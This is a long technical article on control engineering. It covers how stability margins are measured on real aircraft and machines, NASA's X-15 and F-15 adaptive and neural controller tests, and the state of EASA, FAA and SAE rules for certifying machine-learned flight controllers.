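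For the same reason, a designer cannot use the architecture to show that the learned mode meets a settling-time requirement. In the example with a threshold of 0.81, the network could swing x between −0.8 and 0.8 indefinitely without triggering the monitor. A designer could make the permitted range shrink after each step command, so that the monitor forces the output to settle. The backup would then have to settle the output from the edge of that range in the remaining time, so the guaranteed settling time would depend on the backup. A tighter range would also trigger the monitor more often, which would lose some of the performance that justified using the network.

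The monitor is even less able to check margins, because they describe what would happen if the plant changed. A learned loop with a phase margin of 1° can behave perfectly on the nominal plant, so the monitor has nothing to detect. If an actuator then slows and destabilizes the loop, the monitor can detect the growing oscillation, but the backup has to control the same slower actuator. The backup therefore needs adequate margins of its own, which engineers can check by linear analysis if it is a classical controller. They also have to calculate its safe set for every plant it may face, including those with the faults that are likely to make the network fail.

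## Measurements on hardware and in flight

The margins in the previous sections come from models of the plant. Engineers can also measure margins on the real machine without knowing the equations of the plant or the controller. The measurement works on both neural networks and classical controllers, but its result holds only for the conditions and signal sizes tested.

### Measuring the loop with a frequency sweep

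The engineer adds a small test signal d to the controller's output on its way to the actuator. The usual choice is a sine wave whose frequency rises slowly, called a frequency sweep. The loop stays closed, so the controller keeps the plant stable during the test. A recorder stores the signal just before the injection point, w, and the signal just after it, x = w + d. Since x passes through the actuator, plant, sensors and controller and returns as w, the loop transfer function at each frequency is

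L(iω) = −w/x.

Here w and x are complex numbers that give each signal's amplitude and phase at that frequency, and the minus sign accounts for the sign reversal in the feedback loop. The engineer plots L and reads off the margins as usual.

For the antenna motor with actuator lag, a test signal of amplitude 1 at 4.47 rad/s gives x an amplitude of 1.2 and w an amplitude of 0.2, with the two in phase. The ratio of w to x is 1/6, so the gain margin is 6. At 1.56 rad/s both signals have an amplitude of 1.36, and the phase difference between them, 43°, is the phase margin. The engineer can measure the gain margin this way without raising the gain. This avoids the difficulty that Townsend and Raymond described, in which the least stable mode ends a flight test before the other modes reach their limits.

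Recording d and x is enough, because L = d/x − 1. *FPGA-based feedback control of quantum optics experiments with the open source software* (2023) uses an equivalent formula on a loop that keeps a laser tuned to an optical cavity. The loop contains a piezoelectric actuator whose response is too complicated to characterise easily on its own. The experimenter measures the whole loop, then divides out the known responses of the controller and filter, which leaves the actuator's response.

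A sweep captures the real actuator lag, computing delay and structural vibration, including effects that nobody thought to model. But it takes time, because a good estimate needs several cycles, and one cycle at 0.06 Hz, the lowest frequency in the middle row of the military margin table, lasts 17 s. Bosworth and Burken (1997), in *Tailored Excitation for Multivariable Stability-Margin Measurement Applied to the X-31A Nonlinear Simulation*, name this as a drawback of measuring margins in flight, because an aircraft cannot hold some conditions, such as a high angle of attack, for long.

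A faster method replaces the sweep with a sum of many sine waves. Grauer used such signals on a small uncrewed aircraft, the Bat-4, and tracked its stability margins from the latest 20 s of data, without a prior model. The tests included an emulated stuck tail surface and an added delay in the command path. A method like this could warn of a shrinking margin while the output still looks normal, which the safety monitors in the previous section cannot do.

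Aircraft with several loops also need a test that covers the loops together, because testing one at a time can miss the effect of simultaneous changes, as the spinning satellite showed. Burken (1992) extracted the multi-loop counterpart of the distance to −1 from flight data. He checked the method by raising and lowering the feedback gain from roll rate to aileron by 20%.

### Coherence and signal size

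Wind and sensor noise also move the signals, so the engineer has to check how much of the recorded response the test signal caused. Coherence measures this at each frequency:

γ² = |S_dw|² / (S_dd·S_ww).

S_dw is the cross-spectrum of d and w, which measures what the two signals have in common, averaged over several stretches of data. S_dd and S_ww are the power spectra of d and w. A coherence of 1 means a linear response to the test signal explains all of w, and a coherence near zero means it explains almost none.

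Low coherence can make the measured margins biased as well as uncertain. If only wind excites the loop, w and x are identical, and the formula gives L = −1 at every frequency, whatever the real loop is. With a weak test signal, the usual estimate from w and x lies between the true value and −1. If wind contributes as much power as the test signal, the estimated distance from −1 is half the true distance. Comparing both w and x with d removes this bias when the record is long enough, because the wind is unrelated to d.

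A nonlinear controller can also lower the coherence, because part of its output is at frequencies that were not in the input. But high coherence does not prove that a controller is linear. A clean sweep at one amplitude can give a precise result that is wrong at other amplitudes, so the engineer has to repeat the sweep at several. For the ReLU network in the section on linearisation, a sweep that keeps the error below 1° would give a gain margin of 6, while one in which the error swings by 2° would give about 1.8.

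*No More Differentiator in PID* (2018) tested a nonlinear controller in this way on precision positioning equipment. The controller adds phase lead by resetting part of its internal state at certain moments. Describing functions predicted its frequency response well, but the measured sensitivity peaks were slightly higher than predicted, so resetting had added slightly less phase than expected. The controller still raised the bandwidth from 150 Hz to about 200 Hz. Its nonlinearity is simple and known, whereas the response of a neural network with many inputs can depend on signal size in more complicated ways.

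### Estimating worst-case gain from data

The same recording can give a guaranteed margin through the small-gain theorem. The ratio of w to d has the same magnitude as L/(1+L). If its peak over all frequencies is M, the loop stays stable for any fractional change in gain smaller than 1/M. For the antenna motor with actuator lag, M is 1.36, so the gain can rise or fall by 73%.

The engineer can find a tolerable delay in a similar way. Delaying a signal by τ changes it by at most τ times the size of its rate of change, so the engineer multiplies the measured ratio by the frequency and finds the peak of the product. For the antenna motor, this peak is 2.43 per second, which guarantees stability for delays up to 1/2.43, or 0.41 s. The true delay margin is 0.48 s.

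*State-Compensation-Linearization-Based Stability Margin Analysis for a Class of Nonlinear Systems* (2024) extends this approach to certain nonlinear loops. The method divides the closed loop into parts, uses frequency sweeps to measure a gain and the same gain multiplied by frequency, and calculates limits on gain change and delay for the whole system. It would apply to a loop with an unrestricted neural network only if that loop belonged to the class of systems the paper covers.

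If the loop is linear with one input and one output, the engineer can also find the worst-case gain without a sweep. The engineer records the response to any input, reverses the recording in time, rescales it and uses it as the next input. Repeating this concentrates the signal at the frequency where the gain is highest.

Data alone give a lower bound on the worst-case gain, because an untested signal might produce a larger one. If one does, the calculated margin is too large and overstates how safe the loop is. A fine frequency sweep makes this error small in a linear loop. If the loop contains a neural network, however, the worst signal may look nothing like a sine wave, and no finite number of recordings can rule out a larger gain without some limit on how the network behaves between the recorded signals.

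### The X-15's adaptive controller

The X-15 was a rocket aircraft that flew from dense air to the edge of space, where its control surfaces had almost no effect. One of the three aircraft had an adaptive controller, the MH-96, which adjusted its own gains in flight. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the controller compared the aircraft's rotation rate with the output of a simple model of the desired response and multiplied the difference by a variable gain. A gain changer raised this gain until the loop began to oscillate slightly at the edge of instability, then adjusted it to keep the oscillation below a set amplitude.

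The intended operating point therefore had almost no upper gain margin. In exchange, the aircraft followed the model closely at nearly every speed and altitude, and the designers did not need accurate aerodynamic data. Pilots rated this aircraft about the same as the two with conventional controllers in most phases of flight, and better where the air was thin. During re-entry, its higher gain damped oscillations earlier, before the forces on the aircraft built up.

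The gain changer relied on the oscillation to detect that the gain was too high, and several things could hide or imitate it:

- Play in the mechanical linkages meant that small movements did not reach the control surfaces. The loop stayed effectively open, and the gain could drift above the stable limit until a larger disturbance closed it.
- Electrical noise, turbulence and the pilot's own movements looked like oscillation, so the gain fell when the aircraft needed it.
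- Large, slow commands could saturate the electronics and mask the oscillation, so the gain rose too far.

Engineers found some of these problems on a ground simulator with real control hardware and reduced them before flight, but others remained. The horizontal tail controlled both pitch and roll, and its actuators could move at no more than 26° per second. On two flights, pitch control used up all the available movement, and the pilot briefly lost control of roll.

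On 15 November 1967, the X-15 broke up and its pilot, Michael Adams, died. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, describe it as the only aerospace accident in which a vehicle with adaptive flight control lost its crew. Barshi, Statler and Orr report in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* that one minute after launch, at about 90,000 feet, the motor of a wingtip experiment began to arc and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. The experiment had not flown at high altitude before, and managers had not required a test of its equipment under those conditions.

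Warning lights came on, the pitch and roll dampers disengaged, and the aircraft drifted in yaw. Ground controllers saw signs of trouble but kept telling Adams the flight looked good. A cockpit instrument with two display modes probably added to the confusion. Adams reported a spin just under four minutes after launch.

The aircraft came out of the spin after 29 s, in an inverted dive. Seven seconds later, the adaptive controller entered a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation that drove the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate. The aircraft broke up 17 s later. Barshi and colleagues attribute the break-up to the loads from this oscillation. They conclude that Adams could probably have prevented the oscillation by switching the adaptive controller off, as the procedure required, when he took manual control.

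So the controller did not start the accident, but its oscillation destroyed an aircraft that had already left the spin. The controller had flown 64 times without losing the aircraft. Those 64 successes support only a failure rate below 4.6% per flight, by the formula in the section on simulation, and only if the next flight resembles the earlier ones. The accident flight combined an electrical fault, an unusual attitude and a saturated actuator.

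A later review explained the limit cycle using describing functions, a method available to engineers at the time. NASA (2015) quotes Orr's view that designers who rely only on simulation might not have found this case. NASA used the lessons in an adaptive controller for its Space Launch System rocket. That controller adds adaptation to a fixed-gain design, and its designers tied it directly to classical stability margins. It increases the response when tracking error is too large and reduces it when unwanted oscillation appears. In 2013, NASA tested the software over more than 100 trajectories on an F/A-18 aircraft that imitated the rocket's motion.

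### Neural networks on the F-15

NASA later flew a neural network that adapted in service, on a heavily modified F-15 with extra control surfaces, called canards, ahead of the wing. A conventional controller calculated the surface movements that would make the aircraft follow a reference model, and the network added a correction. For pitch, this correction was a weighted sum of seven signals, such as the tracking error, its integral and the angle of attack. The weights changed 80 times a second in response to the remaining error:

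dW/dt = −G(U·B + L·U·W),

where W holds the weights, B the network's inputs and U the error signal. G sets the speed of adaptation, and L, which is not the loop transfer function here, adds damping. Engineers limited the size of the weights and added a dead zone, a range of small errors that caused no adaptation. With its weights held fixed, the network is linear, so ordinary margins apply to it exactly.

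**A stuck tail surface.** *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) reports tests in which the left half of the horizontal tail stopped responding. Pulling the stick then produced more roll than pitch. Two pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and rated the handling from 1 (best) to 10 (worst).

Adaptation generally helped in pitch. In one test it moved the response peak from 2.1 to almost 3 rad/s, which made the aircraft feel less sluggish. It also reduced the unwanted roll in that test by about 30%. In roll, one pilot experienced a pilot-induced oscillation in two of his three tests. He rated precise tracking in roll at 7 in both. With the same failures and no adaptation, he had rated precise tracking overall at 4 and 3.

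Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the problem by putting the recorded weights into a linear model and changing them one at a time. A pitch weight that reduced the coupling between the axes had also distorted the roll response. A larger roll weight would have corrected this, but the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone even during the oscillation, so the weight did not change. A smaller dead zone would have let the network respond, but might have made it too sensitive to ordinary errors.

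The pilots adapted too. One rated precise tracking with the stuck surface at 5 on his first attempt and at 3 on a later day, both times without the network. Their adaptation made it harder to measure any improvement from the network.

**A destabilised aircraft.** In the second series of tests, the canards moved with the angle of attack, which made the aircraft less stable. *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, by Bosworth, gives the margins with and without adaptation. The aircraft had no equipment for injecting a programmed sweep, so the pilots moved the stick back and forth at increasing frequency. The stick commands also had a feedforward path around the loop, so the recorded signals did not give L directly. Bosworth instead calculated L by multiplying the aircraft's measured response by a model of the controller. He checked the model by reconstructing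 the closed-loop response, which closely matched a direct measurement.

The canard setting in the table is normally 1, and more negative values are more destabilising. The gain margins are lower limits, which show how far the gain can fall. The delay margins follow from the published phase margins and crossover frequencies.

| Canard setting | Without adaptation: gain, phase and delay margins | With adaptation: gain, phase and delay margins |
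|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −5.3 dB, 47°, 0.24 s | −6.3 dB, 47°, 0.21 s |
| −1.0 | −3.1 dB, 41°, 0.24 s | −6.5 dB, 47°, 0.20 s |
| −1.25 | −2.5 dB, 28°, 0.21 s | −4.6 dB, 41°, 0.22 s |
| −1.5 | −1.7 dB, 17°, 0.15 s | −5.0 dB, 46°, 0.21 s |
| −1.75 | −0.6 dB, 12°, 0.12 s | not flown |

The middle row of the military table requires a gain margin of 6 dB and a phase margin of 45°. No setting meets both requirements without adaptation, but the two mildest settings do with it, and the setting of −1.5 then misses only the gain requirement, by 1 dB. This is a clear improvement, although the network's learning rule did not include a margin. Adaptation also raised the crossover frequency, which slightly reduced the delay margin at the two mildest settings.

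These margins apply to the network with its weights held at their average over the sweep, a choice Bosworth calls somewhat arbitrary. In flight, the weights kept changing. The sweep itself changed them greatly, because the aircraft could not follow the fast stick movements and the network adapted to the resulting error. When a pilot repeated the sweep at a setting of −1.5, one weight reached its limit and the loop gain rose further. The aircraft then followed the reference model more closely, but it had less upper gain margin, and a resonance began to appear at about 15 rad/s.

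With an adaptive controller, a sweep can change the margins it is meant to measure. A frozen controller avoids this problem. Bosworth recommends that the adaptation use a measurement of the stability margin, because otherwise the network can't respond to a shrinking margin until oscillations begin.

### A sweep of a neural controller on an industrial machine

*End-to-End Low-Level Neural Control* (Hartmann, Stranghöner and Neumann, 2025) reports a frequency sweep of a frozen neural network on real hardware. The hardware floats a flat carrier a few millimetres above a tile containing 24 coils. Without feedback, the carrier would not float stably. The network receives the desired position and readings from 50 magnetic sensors, and sets the coil currents 4,000 times a second.

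Hartmann and colleagues trained the network to imitate the manufacturer's controller on 4.6 hours of recordings. Ordinary imitation failed to levitate the carrier because small errors built up, so they repeatedly disturbed the carrier during recording and let the manufacturer's controller recover. Only one of three settings for a penalty on large weights produced a network that followed new commands consistently.

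The network has four recurrent layers of 256 units, making it far larger than those in the section on stability proofs. In a million runs, its longest computing time was 242 µs, just under the 250 µs available for each update. A version with two layers of 512 units took up to 478 µs, so the hardware limited the network's size.

In the step test, the commanded position and angle jumped by up to 0.8 mm and 0.8° in all six directions of motion at once. The network kept control in 100 random trials. In the sweep, the command was a sine wave of 0.5 mm or 0.5° in one direction at a time, from 0.1 to 25.6 Hz. The loop stayed stable throughout, but the network generally had more phase lag and a higher resonant peak than the manufacturer's controller, most of all in rotation about the vertical axis.

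The network also had a steady-state error of up to 0.5 mm or 0.5°. A second network, which shifts the command to cancel the expected error, removed most of it. On a random path, the average height error was 0.012 mm for the manufacturer's controller, 0.091 mm for the network alone and 0.021 mm with the correction. The correction does not respond to the actual error, as integral action would, so a new load could bring the error back. The network did keep the carrier floating with loads of up to 325 g, although the recordings included no loads.

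The study gives no settling time, percentage overshoot, gain margin or phase margin. The sweep measured the closed-loop response from command to position, which does not determine L because the network receives the command and the sensor readings separately and can treat them differently. To find the margins, the researchers would have to inject the test signal at the coil currents. They would also need a multi-loop analysis like Burken's, because the coils drive six motions at once. The sweep used only one amplitude, so it does not show how strongly the response depends on signal size.

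### Tokamaks, racing drones and the X-62A

Other learned controllers have run on more demanding machines, but most were evaluated on task performance instead of margins. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center reported that a network trained by RL in simulation had controlled the plasma in a real tokamak fusion device, commanding all 19 control coils 10,000 times a second. Their 2023 follow-up reported up to 65% better plasma shape accuracy in simulation and less long-term error in the plasma current, and confirmed the approach with new experiments. Tracking errors measure how well a controller performs on the tested discharges, but not how much extra delay or gain it would tolerate.

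Racing drones test learned control near the limits of the actuators. In results published in 2023, a University of Zurich drone won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Its learned policy commanded thrust and rotation rates, and a conventional inner-loop controller produced those rates. An engineer could therefore measure ordinary margins for the inner loop but would have to test the learned outer loop separately. The drone had good average speed, but most of its ten losses involved a collision, a failure rate far too high for a certified aircraft.

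The X-62A is a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test experimental flight software. In 2023, the Air Force and the research agency DARPA flew it under the control of learned policies in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots on board could switch off the learned software, but DARPA reported that they did not need to during the dogfights. The flights showed that the software could control the real aircraft, with its real delays, through fast manoeuvres. But the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, so those flights do not count as 21 tests of a single, unchanged controller.

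## Rules for approving machine-learned components

A learned controller can do well in every kind of test described so far and still be denied approval, because aviation authorities also assess whether the manufacturer's process for developing the software can be trusted.

Complete training records do not ensure that a controller is robust. Venkataraman and Seiler's policy for Doyle's plant would have lacked a usable gain margin even if they had documented its training perfectly. Good measured margins are not sufficient either, because engineers who do not know what data shaped a network can say little about its behaviour where they have not measured it.

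### Where conventional software assurance breaks down

DO-178C is the standard that US and European authorities accept for aircraft software. Developers write requirements for the software as a whole, refine them into low-level requirements detailed enough to program from, and then write the code. They record which requirement each piece of code serves and which tests check it. They also measure how much of the code the tests run, because code that no test reaches points to a missing test or a function that nobody asked for.

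The amount of evidence required depends on the assurance level, which runs from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. The basic control laws of a fly-by-wire airliner are normally level A because, if they fail, the crew may be unable to fly the aircraft.

A neural network's code is short, and a developer can trace it to a written description of the network that lists every parameter. But the parameters themselves do not trace to requirements. In Agyei and colleagues' reactor controller, the 4,096 parameters between the hidden layers came from a simulator, a reward and a random seed, and none of them corresponds to a limit on overshoot or settling time.

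Measuring how much of the code the tests run also stops being useful for neural networks. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can reach 100% coverage, because every unit of a network takes part in every calculation. In the airspeed example from the section on linearisation, a test at 100 m/s can run the same code as one at 120 m/s, where the loop could be unstable.

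In 2021, the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE published a joint analysis of these gaps, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, to explain why existing standards "cannot be reliably used" for AI. Aviation Today (2021) reported that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had proposed "learning assurance", which moves scrutiny from the code to the data and the training. EASA considered the hardest part to be guaranteeing that a network trained on sampled data performs well enough on new data.

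Learning assurance adds a second development cycle to the usual one. Developers first define the conditions in which the network will operate, collect and check data for those conditions, train the network and verify it on separate data. They then build the trained network into the aircraft's software and verify it again, because the avionics computer may use different code and arithmetic from the training computer. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that engineers must integrate the network before they can check whether the installed version still matches the trained one.

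### The position in December 2026

No authority has final, detailed rules for machine-learned aircraft components. Five documents set out what the authorities and standards bodies expect or propose.

| Document | Status | Kinds of learning covered |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | last final issue, March 2024 | mainly supervised learning, completed before service |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 3 | proposed in June 2026 | adds RL |
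| EASA rulemaking proposal NPA 2025-07 | comments closed in March 2026 | supervised and unsupervised learning |
| FAA roadmap, Version I | strategy published in 2024 | networks that stay fixed in service come first |
| ARP6983 / ED-324, Issue 1 | draft in August 2025 | supervised learning, completed before service |

In supervised learning, each training example comes with the correct output. In unsupervised learning, the algorithm looks for patterns in examples without correct outputs.

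EASA's concept papers are guidance for early applicants, not law. EASA (2026) said in its announcement of the proposed third issue that the issue extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to "advanced automation", in which a human may supervise remotely or not at all. The consultation ended on 12 August, and EASA still labelled the issue "proposed" in early December. The announcement does not mention controllers that keep learning in service.

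NPA 2025-07 is the first step towards binding rules. EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, written in response to the EU's AI Act. The proposal leaves reinforcement learning for later, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA had not yet published its responses to comments on the first proposal. EASA's terms of reference for the rulemaking task include all related certification specifications among the documents to amend, so a later proposal could deal with flight controls directly.

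The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* is a strategy and sets no detailed certification rules. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA's first approvals will be for learned AI, in uses where a failure would do little harm. Urban Air Mobility News reported that the FAA planned a policy statement asking applicants to disclose their use of AI and discuss a certification path at the start of development.

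**SAE and EUROCAE.** SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) outlines a draft joint standard that would do for machine learning what DO-178C does for ordinary software. The first issue covers only supervised learning, excludes learning in service, applies to nothing more critical than level C, and leaves RL to a second issue. The first ballot produced about 1,800 comments. The working group was then aiming for June 2026, but EUROCAE has also listed a target of 31 December 2026, so an applicant cannot count on a final text this year.

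### Why these documents do not yet reach inner-loop controllers

An inner-loop controller computes, many times a second, the commands that keep an aircraft stable. On a fly-by-wire airliner it would usually be level A. The SAE and EUROCAE draft cannot be used for a component above level C, and the joint working group has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA as initially refusing applications whose machine-learned parts include level A or B items. A less critical controller might qualify, such as one that only improves ride comfort and that the crew can switch off.

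The training method is a further obstacle. The FAA has described six characteristics that it expects applicants to turn into requirements for a trained model:

- precision, or how closely the output matches the expected output in the data
- behaviour inside and outside the intended operating conditions
- expected error in use
- statistical confidence in the output
- sensitivity to small changes in the input
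- completeness of the data over the range of valid inputs

Measuring precision requires a correct output for each input. A reinforcement learning (RL) policy has no such outputs because its training data contain only rewards. A controller trained to imitate an existing one has the existing controller's outputs as its correct outputs, so it fits the supervised category. However, Izzo and colleagues found that networks with the same average error can have very different delay margins. An imitation network could therefore meet a precision requirement but fail a margin requirement.

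Sensitivity describes only the network, whereas a stability margin also depends on the plant. For the unstable plant ẋ = x + u from the section on proofs, a network that computes u = −0.5x is six times less sensitive to its input than one that computes u = −3x, but only the more sensitive network stabilises the plant.

The word "stability" can also mislead. EASA's 2024 concept paper uses it to mean that a trained model's output changes little when its input changes slightly, not that a closed loop returns to equilibrium. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) lists questions for authorities to ask applicants about subjects such as the intended function, the data, robustness and monitoring in service. None of these questions covers gain or phase margins, and neither do the FAA's six characteristics or the SAE and EUROCAE outline. The margins in other documents still apply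 to a learned controller, but the new documents offer little help in showing that a network has them.

EASA's classification of AI also suits decision aids better than controllers, because its levels depend on how much a human user oversees the system or intervenes. A pilot can oversee an aircraft's flight but cannot review 50 actuator commands a second, so it is unclear whether an inner-loop network belongs with systems under human oversight or with advanced automation.

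### The Collins altitude adviser

None of these documents names a learned inner-loop controller that an aviation authority has approved. The nearest example is a Collins Aerospace advisory function that recommends an efficient cruising altitude to the pilot. It uses a small neural network in place of a conventional algorithm that needs much more computation. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so the function is only level D.

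Bezzecchi and colleagues, including Cofer, who works at Collins, describe how the company reached agreement with the FAA on the evidence. It gave the FAA a paper covering the network's design and operating conditions, the origin of its training data, the training procedure, and test results against the requirements. They then agreed on a means of compliance and recorded it in an issue paper, which the FAA uses to settle new certification questions case by case. Although the network was only one part of a larger program, the FAA did not relax the assurance requirements.

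The case shows that a trained network can fit into existing procedures, but it is a weak precedent for a feedback controller. A controller's output affects its own next input, whereas a poor recommendation from this network does not by itself change what the network receives a fiftieth of a second later. Engineers could also compare this network with the algorithm it replaced. They could make a similar comparison for a network trained to imitate a slow but trusted controller, but not for an RL policy.

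Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA to grant its first formal approvals of machine-learning applications by the end of 2025. EASA's September 2026 conference paper mentions no such approvals, and its examples for aircraft are systems that assist the crew.

### What earlier studies found about adaptive controllers

NASA was studying how to certify adaptive flight control well before the current documents existed. Jacklin (2008), in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, explained that adaptive controllers with learning algorithms had not reached commercial aircraft because developers lacked an agreed certification process, tools to analyse whether the adaptation is stable and converges, and measures of performance in abnormal flight conditions.

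A later report for NASA, *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems* (Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues, 2015), traced the difficulty to civil certification's assumption that developers can completely specify and verify correct behaviour before a system enters service. Tests before delivery cover only some of the parameter values an adaptive controller may later use. The controller's code stays the same as its parameters change, so a check of the installed software would show no difference even if the margins had fallen.

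Limits on the parameters make the problem smaller. The network that NASA flew on the F-15 had seven weights for pitch, each limited in size. An engineer could fix each weight at its highest or lowest value and compute the margins of all 128 resulting linear loops. But a loop can be stable at all the extremes and unstable somewhere between them, and these calculations don't account for the weights changing. To cover those changes, the applicant needs evidence about the learning rule, and Jacklin identified that evidence as missing. NASA's later controller for the Space Launch System avoids part of this difficulty by limiting how much the adaptive part can do.

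### Medical devices and planned changes

US regulators can approve changes to a learned medical device in advance. Since late 2022, the law has let a manufacturer include a predetermined change control plan in its application. FDA guidance finalised in December 2024 applies this provision to software that uses AI. The plan describes the intended changes, the method for developing, testing and releasing each one, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A plan may include automatic updates and updates that differ between patient groups.

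This suits a controller that stays frozen between updates. The maker of an insulin pump could commit to retraining the pump's network once a year and releasing the new version only if it meets fixed limits on overshoot and settling time in a set of simulated patients, including some with unusual insulin sensitivity. Each version would have its own test results. Both the guidance and the FDA's separate guidance on closed-loop devices leave those limits to the manufacturer.

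A controller that adjusts itself every day is harder to fit into such a plan, because nobody can run a full set of tests between adjustments. The manufacturer can instead present the adaptation as part of the original design and test the device while it adapts. In May 2023 the FDA cleared the dosing software of the iLet, an insulin delivery system that starts from the user's body weight and then adapts its doses. The main trial followed 326 people for 13 weeks and compared average blood glucose under the iLet with that under the patients' usual treatment. The iLet is an adaptive controller designed by engineers, not a neural network trained by RL, but its clearance shows that a regulator will accept adaptation inside a feedback loop on clinical evidence. Such a trial can show how patients fare overall, but it does not measure how much extra delay or gain the loop would tolerate in any one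 patient.

### What an applicant would have to argue

The FAA's flutter circular lets a manufacturer justify criteria other than the standard margins, and the issue paper process lets the manufacturer and the agency agree on unfamiliar evidence. EASA has similar instruments, called special conditions and certification review items, and already uses them for early machine-learning applications. A manufacturer could therefore apply today to certify a learned inner-loop controller, but would have to develop most of the argument itself.

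*AMLAS*, a method from the University of York, gives developers a structure for arguing that a machine-learned component is safe. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to RL, using a wheeled vehicle that has to reach a target without a collision. A flight controller would need further claims about stability. For a frozen network, the argument would probably have to establish the following:

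1. **The criteria are adequate.** The applicant states the required response and margins over a defined range of speeds, altitudes and loadings, and explains why they are enough for a nonlinear controller.
2. **The network meets them throughout that range.** Margins at selected operating points need a proved limit on how the network's slope varies between those points, and large signals need a proof or tests of their own.
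3. **The training was sound.** In RL, the simulator and the reward take the place of a labelled data set. The applicant has to compare the simulator with measurements, including in the unusual states that the policy visited during training.
4. **The installed network is the one that the engineers analysed.** It must give the same outputs on the aircraft's computer and finish in time. The magnetic levitation network of Hartmann and colleagues only just did, so a slower processor would probably miss the deadline.
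5. **The aircraft stays safe outside the range.** Something has to detect that the aircraft has left the analysed conditions and respond.

EASA's request for a quantified bound on generalisation poses a problem for the third claim. The usual statistical bounds assume that service data and test data come from the same distribution. But a controller helps determine which states the aircraft reaches, so a small change in the network also changes the data it receives. A proof about the closed loop avoids this problem because it covers every state in a set, however often each one occurs.

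EASA wants engineers and authorities to be able to understand a model's behaviour well enough to justify it. This may be easier for a network used as a controller than for an image classifier, because control engineers already use linearised gains at each operating point to explain a controller's behaviour, although this works only for small motions.

### Old margins, new criteria or monitors

Specialists disagree about what evidence is sufficient. Sarhadi would keep gain and delay tests for every controller, which would allow a direct comparison between learned and classical designs. But the required margins come from experience with aircraft whose controllers were mostly linear and changed smoothly between test points. A network that barely meets the 6 dB gain margin and 45° phase margin at the same points may be less robust than the aircraft on which the Air Force based those requirements.

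Others look for criteria that remain meaningful for nonlinear systems, such as the delay margin that Cao and Hovakimyan prefer or the provable disk margin of Junnarkar and colleagues. The FAA's six characteristics are also new criteria, but they concern the accuracy of the trained model rather than the loop around it. Choosing a required value is difficult for all of these criteria. The military margins are based on decades of service, and no comparable record exists for a provable disk margin or a network's sensitivity.

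The authorities also differ on how much weight to give the development process. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that the SAE and EUROCAE draft emphasises this process over evaluation of the finished model. This concern seems justified for feedback controllers, since engineers can measure a frozen network's margins directly but cannot infer them from its training records. Those records still matter for conditions the measurements did not cover.

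The ASTM standard for run-time assurance allows the learned function a lower assurance level than its monitor and recovery function. EASA looks stricter, because it does not lower a learned component's level merely because the component is part of a larger system. The two positions can be reconciled if an independent backup makes the network's failure less dangerous. ARP4754, the existing standard for aircraft systems, can allow one function to be level A and another level C if a catastrophe would require both to fail. A network at level C would then fall within the first issue of the SAE and EUROCAE standard, provided its developers used supervised learning.

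EASA may lower the required assurance level by one step for AI systems that make operations safer overall, according to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of the agency's proposed concept paper. The reduction would not apply where a failure could be catastrophic, which excludes most inner-loop flight controllers.

The main remaining difficulty for a monitored design is independence, because the network and its backup would share actuators and usually sensors. If one slow actuator could destabilise both loops, the argument for treating the network as level C would fail.
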